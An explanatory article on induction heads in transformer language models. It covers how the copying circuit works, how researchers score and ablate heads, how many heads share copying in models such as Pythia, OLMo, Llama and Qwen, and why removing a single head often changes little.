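# Induction in Large Language Models: Copying Spread Across Many Heads, and Copying by Meaning

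## How induction heads copy and how they are tested

Induction is how a large language model continues a pattern that has already occurred in its prompt. If "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" twice in a story, then at the third "Mrs" induction raises the probability of "Dursley". Whatever words A and B are, if B followed A earlier in the prompt, induction makes B more likely when A appears again. Induction is one form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information or examples in the prompt without a change to its weights, the numbers set during training.

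Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, traced this behaviour in very small models to components they named induction heads. Later research found induction heads in much larger models, along with concept induction heads, which copy whole words instead of single tokens, and heads that perform fuzzy induction, copying when the match is only approximate. In the larger models, many heads often share the copying, so it is hard to tell what each one contributes.

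### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare word usually takes several tokens. One example in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) is the bird name "waxwing", which takes three: "w", "ax" and "wing".

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer in turn adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a score, called a logit,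 for each item in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

In a typical layer, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately, and attention heads move information from one position to another. Attention heads do this in two steps that use separate weights.

The query-key part of a head determines where it looks. From the residual stream at the current position *i* the head computes a query vector, and from the stream at each position *j* up to *i* it computes a key vector. The better query and key match, the larger the attention weight $a_{i,j}$. A function called softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head writes:

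$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, W_V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, the matrix $W_V$ extracts a value vector from it, and $W_O$ maps the weighted sum back into the stream at position *i*. Because where a head attends is separate from how it transforms what it reads, a head can attend to the right position but write nothing useful, or attend to the wrong position even if it would write something useful from the right one. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so an experimenter can remove one without changing the others in that layer.

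### The two-head circuit

If a prompt contains "w", "ax", "wing", then other text, then "w" again, the right continuation is "ax". The smallest circuit that can produce it has two heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token one place back and writes information about that token into the residual stream. At "ax" it writes the equivalent of "preceded by w", and at "wing" the equivalent of "preceded by ax". This information occupies different directions of the vector from those that encode the token itself, so the stream at "ax" now holds both the current token and the one before it.

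The second is the induction head itself, in a later layer. At the second "w", its query encodes "w". Its keys come from the marks that the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the key at "ax". The head attends to "ax", and its output-value part reads the token's identity and raises its logit. Once the model has produced "ax", the same steps lead it to "wing". Elhage and colleagues describe this mechanism as shifting the key by one token. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in their small models attend to the first token of the text and do nothing.

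Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule applies whatever A and B are, so the heads also work on sequences of random tokens that never occurred in training. The heads don't need a stored table of which tokens go together.

Two experiments on two-layer models test this account. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described replacing a head's attention with an idealised rule and comparing the result with removing the head. He measured the effect on loss, the standard measure of prediction error. For the previous-token head, a rule of attending only to the previous token prevented 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches prevented about 65% of the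 increase, and adding matches on two tokens in a row prevented another 10%. Roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect was therefore not explained by these rules, even in a model this small. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the other experiment, which cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output and kept the second layer's attention and values intact. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the first-layer heads affected accuracy almost entirely through the induction heads they fed.

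There is also more than one way to build the circuit. In GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a version that uses positions instead of marks. An earlier head at the second "w" attends to the first "w" and copies its position number, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Both versions produce the same behavior, which is a good reason to define induction heads by what they do rather than by how they are wired.

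### Why the circuit needs two layers

An attention weight depends only on a query from the current position and a key from the position being compared. In the first layer, the key at "ax" contains "ax" and perhaps its position, but nothing about the "w" before it. An earlier head has to add that information before a later layer's key at "ax" can include it.

Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models each head blends the key of a position with the key of the position before it, in a proportion that the model learns:

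$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The blend, in which σ(α) is always between 0 and 1, performs the function of the previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training than usual.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on inputs of length *n* only if the product of its number of heads, vector width and numerical precision in bits grows at least in proportion to *n*. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, and its precision need only grow with the logarithm of *n*.

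The proof splits the input between two people. Alice knows every second token, all 0s and 1s. Bob knows the tokens in between, one of which is a question mark, and the input ends with another question mark. To solve the induction task, Bob must learn the bit that followed the first question mark. In a one-layer model, each head's output is a ratio of sums in which Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens contribute separate terms, so Alice can send her partial sums in a message of about *hmp* bits and Bob can finish the computation. But Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, and no message shorter than her whole list guarantees that he can recover it. Her list has about *n*/2 bits, so *hmp* cannot be much smaller than that. The theorem does not rule out a very large one-layer solution.

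### Scoring where a head looks and what it writes

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. The second is copying, which means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a head could succeed by using learned patterns of which words tend to follow which.

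The prefix-matching score turns the first property into a number. For a sequence of *N* random tokens given twice, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, average the attention from each repeated token, except the last, to the token that followed it the first time. With *k* for a token's place in the sequence, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

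With five tokens, the prompt is A B C D E A B C D E. The second A is at position 6 and the B that followed the first A is at position 2, so the first term is $a_{6,2}$. The next three are $a_{7,3}$, $a_{8,4}$ and $a_{9,5}$, the attention from the second B to the first C, from the second C to the first D and from the second D to the first E. The sum stops there because the token after the first E belongs to the second copy. If a head's four weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, its score is 3.2 divided by 4, or 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would get about 0.14 on this short prompt. With *N* = 1,000, the length that Bajaj and colleagues use, it would get less than 0.001.

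The details of the test vary between laboratories. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times and average over ten such sequences, while *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) adds up the attention to all earlier repeats and leaves out the most common and least common 4% of the vocabulary. The scores form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cutoff between induction heads and other heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and that some reach 0.98.

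A copying score tests the output-value part of a head. Olsson and colleagues take a head's contribution to the residual stream on random tokens, convert it directly into logits, and measure how much of the increase in logits goes to the attended token rather than to the other tokens in the sample. They rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. A head's prefix-matching and copying scores can differ widely. In their 13-billion-parameter model, a head that takes part in translation scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They guess that later layers process the head's output further, which a score based on the direct route to the logits does not capture.

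Researchers therefore often test prefix matching and copying separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) tested two heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) this way. Both ranked in the top five heads for prefix matching and in the top twenty for contribution to the next token on repeated random text. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* uses only prefix matching, on the grounds that many less relevant heads also copy strongly.

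Raw attention weights can overstate how much information a head moves from a position. An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that receives much attention regardless of its content. A head's weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing to match. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads then attend to such resting positions, where the value vector is small.

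Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. Feucht and colleagues then rescale the results to sum to one. As a result, a sink with a small value vector gets a weight near zero, and the positions from which the head moves information get a larger share.

### Removing and replacing a head's output

A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model depends on it. To test that, researchers can ablate the head, which means removing its contribution and measuring how much worse the model performs. Types of ablation differ in what they substitute for that contribution. Suppose a head outputs 5 on average and 7 on the current prompt along some direction of the residual stream.

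- Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0. It answers whether the model can manage with nothing at all from this head.
- Mean ablation replaces the 7 with 5, the average over some set of texts. It answers whether the model needs the part of the output that varies from text to text.
- Resampling ablation replaces the 7 with whatever the head produced on another input, say 4. It answers whether the model needs the output for this input in particular.

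Zero is an arbitrary value, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that using it can push a model far outside its normal range of states. Later layers may then fail because their input is unusual rather than because they lack the information the head carried. Mean and resampling ablation stay closer to normal operation and preserve whatever is constant across the texts, such as general grammar, but their results depend on which texts are used. Feucht and colleagues average over 1,024 random documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. An average over copying prompts alone would preserve different information. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sensibly treats a large effect from zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head under complete removal.

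The term "zero ablation" also covers more than one operation. Olsson and colleagues zero a head's output but freeze all attention patterns at their original values, so later heads lose the content that head supplied but still attend to the same positions. This protects the second half of the induction circuit when the experimenter removes the first half, so a previous-token head will look less important than under a full ablation. Bajaj and colleagues intervene a step earlier, on the attention scores.

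Ablations can also be coded incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a natural way of coding "zero out this head" that acts after $W_O$ has mixed all the heads of a layer, and so deletes a slice of every head's output. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the two methods gave completely different sets of the five most important heads.

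The same audit shows what a sound ablation claim needs. One requirement is a task the model can do, so that its score has room to fall. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on the copying task but 0.0% on an arithmetic task, where no ablation could show damage. Another is a matched-random control, in which the experimenter ablates the same number of randomly chosen other heads in the same layers, because removing almost anything from a model does some harm. With the corrected method, ablating the five heads that looked most important on one part of the data had a far larger effect on the held-out part than nearly all of 1,000 random draws.

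In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, where it shows the behaviour, and on a corrupted prompt, where it does not, then replaces a component's output in one run with its output from the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Denoising puts clean outputs into the corrupted run to find which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted outputs into the clean run to find which clean outputs are necessary for the behaviour. Noising is a resampling ablation in which the second prompt is chosen deliberately.

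Feucht and colleagues use denoising to find heads that copy tokens. Their clean prompt repeats a random sequence, and the corrupted prompt has different random tokens in its first half, so there is nothing to copy. They insert one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run at a single position and measure how much the probability of the next token in the sequence rises.

The direction matters most when components duplicate each other's work. Suppose either of two heads can copy "ax" unaided. Noising one changes little because the other still copies "ax", and the experimenter may conclude that neither matters. Denoising either one restores the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares this case to an OR gate, a switch that needs only one of its inputs. If the behaviour needs both heads at once, as with an AND gate, noising either one breaks it, and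 denoising only one may have no effect. A variant called path patching narrows the intervention to one route between components. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), for example, uses it to measure how some first-layer heads affect a single later head, apart from their other effects.

### The 2022 hypothesis about in-context learning

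Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match and copy by similarity, might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This broad measure differs from the more familiar sense of the term, few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt.

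Their evidence came from following 34 models through training and ablating single heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with at least two layers, the advantage at the 500th token rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The model's predictions also changed as expected if induction were responsible. It got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which recurs in their sample text, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

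The authors graded their own case by type of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The last column omits the word "causal" because Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each removal takes more compute to evaluate, so the total compute grows faster than the model does. Their evidence for large models was mostly timing, which also fits other explanations. The alternative they took most seriously is that during the same period of training, other heads that build on earlier heads also form, and that above some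 model size these contribute more than induction heads do.

Olsson and colleagues also saw a problem with the ablations they did run. In models without MLPs, and with attention patterns frozen, the heads' contributions nearly add up, so removing one head at a time measures them fairly. The contributions don't add up this way in models with MLPs. They note that an MLP may draw on two heads and still function reasonably well when one is removed, in which case single ablations would understate both. Later ablations in larger models removed heads in groups. Bajaj and colleagues, for instance, removed up to 300 at once from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

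## How many heads share exact copying

Researchers can also count heads by removing them in groups. They rank a model's heads by how strongly each shows the induction pattern, then remove more and more from the top of the ranking until copying stops. The two-layer models that Scherlis examined for Olsson and colleagues often had just one previous-token head and one induction head. In larger models, the count ranges from two heads to about fifty, depending on the model, the copying test, and how high a head must score to be counted.

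### Eleven heads in Pythia 410M

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu counted copying heads in models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. Most of the counts use the same 2,000 prompts. Each 256-token prompt contains filler, the random pair A B, more filler, and then A again. The model gets a prompt right only if it ranks B first among all possible next tokens.

Xu scores each head by its selectivity, which compares the attention it pays to B from the second A with the attention B would get if the head spread its attention evenly:

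$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention from the second A to B}}{1/(T-k)}$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *k* is the number of target positions, which is one for induction. An even spread gives B about 0.4% of the attention, so at a selectivity of 50, B gets about 20%. The maximum score under this formula is 255, yet Xu reports an induction head at 681 and previous-token heads in the millions. Xu probably divided by the head's measured average attention to all the other positions, the method used for the smallest model. A selectivity of 50 would then correspond to about 16% of the attention, so the cutoff changes little.

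Xu then zero-ablates all the heads above a cutoff together, before the layer mixes their outputs, and runs a matched-random control.

Pythia 410M, a model from the research group EleutherAI, has 384 heads and gets 3.7% of the prompts right. Xu first removed the six heads whose outputs had varied most with the prompt during training, and accuracy fell only to 2.1%. Removing three heads chosen by their attention patterns lowered it to 0.85%. Xu then screened all 384 heads and found 11 with a selectivity of at least 50. Removing the eight that scored at least 100 lowered accuracy to 0.10%, and removing all 11 lowered it to zero.

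The first attempts might have fallen short because this model's copying heads are weaker, or because Xu had removed too few of them. Xu concludes that the model has more copying heads, each with a lower score. The strongest head scores 203, compared with 681 in a 124-million-parameter model that has three to six copying heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) had already suggested, as speculation, that wider models spread copying over more heads, lowering each head's score. Xu's comparison fits that idea, but the two models also differ in their training data.

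The figure of 11 depends partly on the method. Xu chose 50 as the standard cutoff because removing every head above it took Pythia 410M to zero, then applied the same cutoff to other models.

### Models of similar size differ

Xu repeated the removals on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMo 1B and OLMoE come from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The table gives each accuracy, with the implied number of correct prompts out of 2,000 in brackets.

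| Model | Total heads | Accuracy before | Heads removed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 3.70% (74) | 8 with selectivity of 100 or more | 0.10% (2) |
| | | | 11 with 50 or more | 0% (0) |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% (81) | 3 with 50 or more | 0.25% (5) |
| | | | 6 with 30 or more | 0.05% (1) |
| | | | 11 with 10 or more | 0% (0) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 1.00% (20) | 2 with 100 or more | 0.05% (1) |
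| OLMoE | 256 | 4.80% (96) | 4 with 30 or more | 0% (0) |

In OLMo 1B, two highly selective heads account for nearly all the copying on this test. Removing weaker heads too, down to a selectivity of 10, made no further difference. In OLMoE, the same four heads pass cutoffs of 30 and 50. Pythia 1B has no such clear boundary, as 3, 6 or 11 heads qualify depending on the cutoff. Several of its weaker heads also attend strongly to the first token.

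The number of copying heads therefore doesn't simply grow with model size. Pythia 410M has more heads above 50 than any of the three larger models. When Xu removed two heads from Pythia 160M, its correct answers fell from 4.7% to 0.05%. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also finds the induction pattern concentrated in a few heads of Pythia 160M. The total number of heads doesn't predict the number of copying heads any better, since Pythia 1B has a third as many heads as Pythia 410M.

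These counts cover only the heads that attend to B. The circuit also needs previous-token heads, and Xu found eight or nine strong ones in each of the billion-parameter models. Removing them reduced copying to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.30% in OLMoE. In Pythia 1B, none of these heads is also an induction head, so the two groups total at least 11 heads even when only three count as induction heads.

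### How much a low baseline can show

One prompt in 2,000 is 0.05 percentage points, so the last steps in these sweeps depend on very few prompts. The difference between removing eight heads and removing 11 is two prompts in Pythia 410M, and the difference between removing six and removing 11 is one prompt in Pythia 1B. Even a result of zero out of 2,000 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 0.15% at the usual 95% confidence level. Large drops, such as the fall from 81 correct prompts to 5 in Pythia 1B, are much more reliable. OLMo 1B had only 20 correct prompts before any heads were removed, so its results are weak evidence that two heads do nearly all of its exact copying.

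A low baseline can also make the group of copying heads look too small. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the logit of B, and B needs a total of 9 to rank first. Removing any two heads takes accuracy to zero, although the other eight are still copying. Accuracy counts only the prompts where B ranks first, so it doesn't measure what those eight contribute. The Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models rank B first on fewer than one prompt in twenty, which suggests that their copying is close to a similar threshold.

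The prompts are probably hard because they contain a single earlier A and no other sign that the text will repeat. Ordinary text has more clues. Xu also tested removing OLMoE's four heads on web text, at positions where the next token had appeared earlier. This reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads in the same layers. The result supports the claim that those four heads copy in real text, but it doesn't show whether other heads help them.

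### Removing tens of heads from larger models

Bajaj and colleagues ran two copying tests on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the number of heads that mattered differed between the tests. The first test resembles Xu's. The prompt lists 500 common words in random order, then repeats one word from the middle of the list. The test measures the probability the model gives to the word that followed it in the list. They averaged over 5,000 random orders and removed heads in order of induction score.

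Before any heads were removed, the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B gave the right word a probability of 7.1%. The probability was still 5.3% with 20 heads removed, but only 0.2% with 30 removed. Removing 30 random heads instead lowered it less, to 2.2%. In the instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 0.42% with one head removed, 0.14% with ten and 0.014% with 30. In the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, it fell more slowly and unevenly, from 4.3% with one head removed to 1.4% with 100. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B started at about 0.1% or less, so there was almost no copying to remove.

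Removing heads only from the upper or the lower half of the layers did less damage than removing the same number from the whole model, so the copying heads in these models are spread across layers. The far end of the curves is not very informative, because in the base models the readings for 150, 200, 250 and 300 removed heads repeat the same one or two values for each model, even when the removed heads were random.

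In the second test, the prompt contains lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and then a final list for the model to copy. Only Llama and Qwen learned to do this reliably, and both did it almost perfectly. The score is how often the model, after producing a letter, produces the one that followed it in the list. When Bajaj and colleagues removed 50 induction heads from the instruction-tuned Llama, its score fell from 0.98 to 0.28, compared with 0.90 when they removed 50 random heads. The instruction-tuned Qwen still scored 0.91 without 25 of its induction heads, but its score fell to zero when they removed 50. Removing 50 random heads left it at 1.00.

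Qwen is the most useful case because it was tested on both tasks. Removing ten heads reduced its single-word copying by about two-thirds, but removing 25 hardly affected its list copying. The number of heads a model seems to need therefore depends on how much its copying ability exceeds what the task requires, which is a good reason not to compare Pythia 1B's three heads directly with Llama's 50. The base models also gave noisier results. Removing 25 random heads from base Llama did slightly more harm than removing 25 induction heads (0.46 against 0.54).

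Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on a related ability, recognising repetition rather than reproducing text. The model sees ten labelled examples and must label a new sequence according to whether it follows a pattern, such as the repetition in "XHXH". Removing the top 31 induction heads, 3% of the model's 1,024 heads, lowered accuracy on patterned letter sequences by 75 to 77 percentage points and on pairs of words from matching categories by 53 to 63 points. Part of this drop may be a shift towards the "no pattern" label, because accuracy on sequences without a pattern rose.

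In one passage Doan and colleagues attribute these losses to removing three heads, but in their table they report the same figures for removing 3% of heads. They also write 3% in their conclusion, where they add that removing 1%, about ten heads, had only a modest effect. They also tested the model on 100 texts in which it had begun to repeat itself. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced the repetition, although removing random heads also reduced it somewhat. The repetition came back when they removed larger fractions of the induction heads.

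Individual neurons in the MLPs are also involved. Doan and colleagues identified "repetition neurons", which become more active when a text starts to repeat. Switching off 250 of them in the last fifth of the layers lowered scores by 38 to 68 points on the same pattern tasks with ten examples. Removing these neurons and the induction heads together lowered scores by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

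### The count depends on the cutoff

Many papers report only how many heads score above a threshold, without removing any. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) counts five induction heads among 192 in a model that compresses the keys and values of each layer into a shared vector. All five are in layer 12, and the paper hypothesizes that the compression pushes them into one layer.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) combines three rules to set its cutoff. It sorts the heads by prefix-matching score and finds the "elbow", the rank where the curve bends most sharply. It also counts the heads above 0.1 and those above 0.3. The number of induction heads is then

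$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\, K_{0.1}),\, K_{0.3}\big)$$

Suppose that in a model, 6 heads score above 0.3, 40 score above 0.1 and the elbow is at rank 18. The rule gives 18 induction heads, whereas the fixed cutoffs alone would give 6 or 40.

Even the same cutoff can give very different counts in different studies. In the 2024 study of pattern matching described earlier, about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B reach 0.3, but Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.34 across the heads of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. With that average, a cutoff of 0.3 would count a large share of the model's heads. The two scores almost certainly measure different things, and Bajaj and colleagues' formula alone does not explain the gap. Their ranking is still informative, because removing top-ranked heads usually did more harm than removing random heads.

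The number of heads also depends on whether one measures prefix matching or copying. In 2022 *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta. Few heads scored high on prefix matching, and nearly all of those were in the upper half of the model. More heads scored high on copying. The study then removed heads in order, from least to most important for 14 language tasks, and added up the scores of the remaining heads. The total for prefix matching fell steeply only after 40% of the heads had been removed, while the total for copying fell steadily from the start, because even heads of little use for the tasks could copy. Doan and colleagues cite this result as evidence that nearly all heads share the ability to copy, but they incorrectly say that the study removed heads in order of copying score.

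### Why training produces several copying heads

Training can produce more copying heads than a task needs. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* shows this in a two-layer model with eight heads in its second layer. Each prompt contains two handwritten characters with random labels, then a third character of the same class as one of the first two, and the model must give the matching label. One induction head is enough for this task, but all eight heads developed some of the induction pattern, and several became strong.

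The researchers then retrained the model from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one switched on in that layer. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, but more slowly than all eight together. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but aren't needed to learn the task. Removing heads after training also showed that their contributions are additive.

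The loss function may explain why a second head keeps learning after a first has begun to copy. The loss is $-\log p$, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right answer, and raising that answer's logit reduces the loss at a rate of $1-p$. Heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, so this rate is the same for every head that can raise the logit, whether or not another head is already raising it. When the model is guessing between two labels, *p* and the rate are both 0.5. At *p* = 0.99 the rate is 0.01, and a head that has not yet formed can reduce the loss only slightly. Heads that learn at similar speeds will therefore tend to strengthen at the same time until the answer is nearly certain. This simple account does not explain how each head starts to copy.

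A head can copy only when the previous-token mark, the match and the output are all in place. The same study illustrates how these three parts interact with a toy model in which three quantities must multiply to a target. With single numbers and a target of 1, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

and the pressure on *a* is $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three start at 0.1, the pressure is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* have already reached 1, it is 0.9. Each part learns slowly until the others are in place, which explains the long wait and then the sudden improvement.

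It may also explain why later copying heads form more easily. The small model had three previous-token heads, each of which could supply more than one induction head, so part of a new induction head's circuit would already exist. Consistent with this, the second head to form in the full model was among the slowest when it had to learn alone, and the researchers suggest that the first head may have helped it.

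Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training collection of ordinary text, also appear in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. Copying well therefore improves a large share of a model's predictions. Godey and Artzi added a component that copies by pointing to an earlier position and raising the probability of the token there. Models with this component relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that models usually rely on as many as they do partly because they have no other component for copying.

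Chance determines which heads do the copying. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times, from different random starts, to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. Xu's measure identified four to six heads in each run. They were all in the first layer in one run and in the last few layers in the others. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that produce them, found another sign that heads affect one another. In Pythia 14M the heads' induction scores mostly moved in the same direction, but in Pythia 160M some heads weakened while others grew stronger.

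The group of induction heads can also change during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu compared the induction heads present when copying first appeared with those present at the end of training, in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Of the heads in at least one of the two groups, only 29% to 33% were in both. Some strong early heads lost the pattern, and other heads acquired it late. The 124-million-parameter model kept the same five heads when its training switched to another collection of web text, but that additional training was short and the model had already learned to copy.

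Some of the heads that lost the pattern became attention sinks, and removing them no longer affected copying. Others began attending to the earlier A instead of the B after it, and copying still depended on them. Counting only the heads that attend to B in the finished model misses this second group.

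## Why removing one head often changes little

Removing a single copying head often causes almost no change in what the model predicts. In 2019, before anyone had described induction heads, Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and found that most contributed little, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Using such results to rank heads by importance assumes that removing head A has the same effect whether or not head B is present. Kadem and Zheng point out that this assumption often fails, for example when the two heads do the same job.

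A small effect can have three causes:

- Saturation: the model was already almost certain of the answer. Nothing replaces the removed head's contribution, but the probability hardly moves.
- Duplication: other heads were already doing the same job, and they carry on exactly as before.
- Compensation, also called self-repair: later components change what they write once the head is gone, and this makes up for part of the loss.

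A duplicate counts as a copying head because it copies in normal use, but a head that starts to copy only after another is removed does not. Saturation is a property of the score and can hide a head's effect regardless of what the other heads do.

### Saturation

Suppose that three copying heads each add 5 to the logit of the right token, and that 999 other tokens have a logit of 0. With *n* of the heads still in place, the probability of the right token is

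$$p = \frac{e^{5n}}{e^{5n} + 999}$$

| Heads left | Logit | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.957 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.129 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Each removal lowers the logit by exactly 5, and no head changes its output. Yet the probability falls by 0.04 with the first removal, 0.83 with the second and 0.13 with the third. An experimenter who removed each head separately would measure three drops of 0.043, or 0.13 in total, although removing all three together lowers the probability by 0.999. Accuracy would be even less sensitive, because the right token still ranks first when only one head is left.

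Loss flattens in the same way when the model is nearly certain. Removing one of the three heads produces 0.6% of the increase in loss from removing all three, and removing two produces 30%.

Removing one head at a time can overstate a head's share as well as understate it, depending on how certain the model was. If the model had only two of these heads, removing either one would lower the probability by 0.83, and the two losses would add up to 1.65, more than the whole probability. This may also happen in Xu's 124-million-parameter model, which gets 16.1% of the copying prompts right. Removing any one of its three main induction heads lowers that by 5 to 10 percentage points, so the three losses add up to between 15 and 30 points. But removing all three together with three previous-token heads lowers it by only 15.3 points.

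### Duplicate heads in a 51-million-parameter model

Xu compared removing heads one at a time with removing them together in the 51-million-parameter model, using the training run whose four codeword heads were all in the first layer. Late in training, the model recalled the codeword on 84.3% of 2,000 test prompts.

| Heads removed | Attention to the codeword | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
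| None | | 0.843 | |
| Head 3 | 0.146 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.139 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.228 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.268 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | | 0.151 | 0.692 |

The accuracy losses from removing each of the four heads alone add up to 0.366, about half the loss from removing all four together. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 0.847, so general damage doesn't explain the difference. Removing all 16 heads in the layer lowered accuracy to 0.129, only a little below the level after removing the four.

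These four heads cannot have compensated for one another, because removing a head doesn't change the outputs of the others in its layer. The most likely explanation is duplication combined with saturation. All four attend to the codeword in the intact model, and a prompt counts as correct however narrowly the codeword ranks first. The margin may be wide enough that the codeword still ranks first without head 3, but not without head 15. This would also explain why the losses from removing single heads differ by a factor of 20 when their attention weights differ by a factor of less than two.

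The experiment doesn't rule out compensation by later layers, because Xu left them free to respond. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers of the otherwise intact model lowered accuracy only to 0.826, but heads that do little when the model is intact might do more after other heads are removed.

Duplication can also occur earlier in the circuit, among the previous-token heads. Suppose two of them mark "ax" as preceded by "w", and each mark adds 6 to the match between the induction head's query and the key at "ax". If 100 other positions have a match of 0, the induction head gives "ax" 99.9% of its attention. Removing one previous-token head lowers this only to 80%, because the attention weight was close to its maximum, so the logit of "ax" barely falls. Removing both lowers the attention to 1%.

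### Removing five heads and removing a larger group

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested larger groups of heads and found them from the model's weights alone. The method scores how well each component's output lines up with what a later component reads:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

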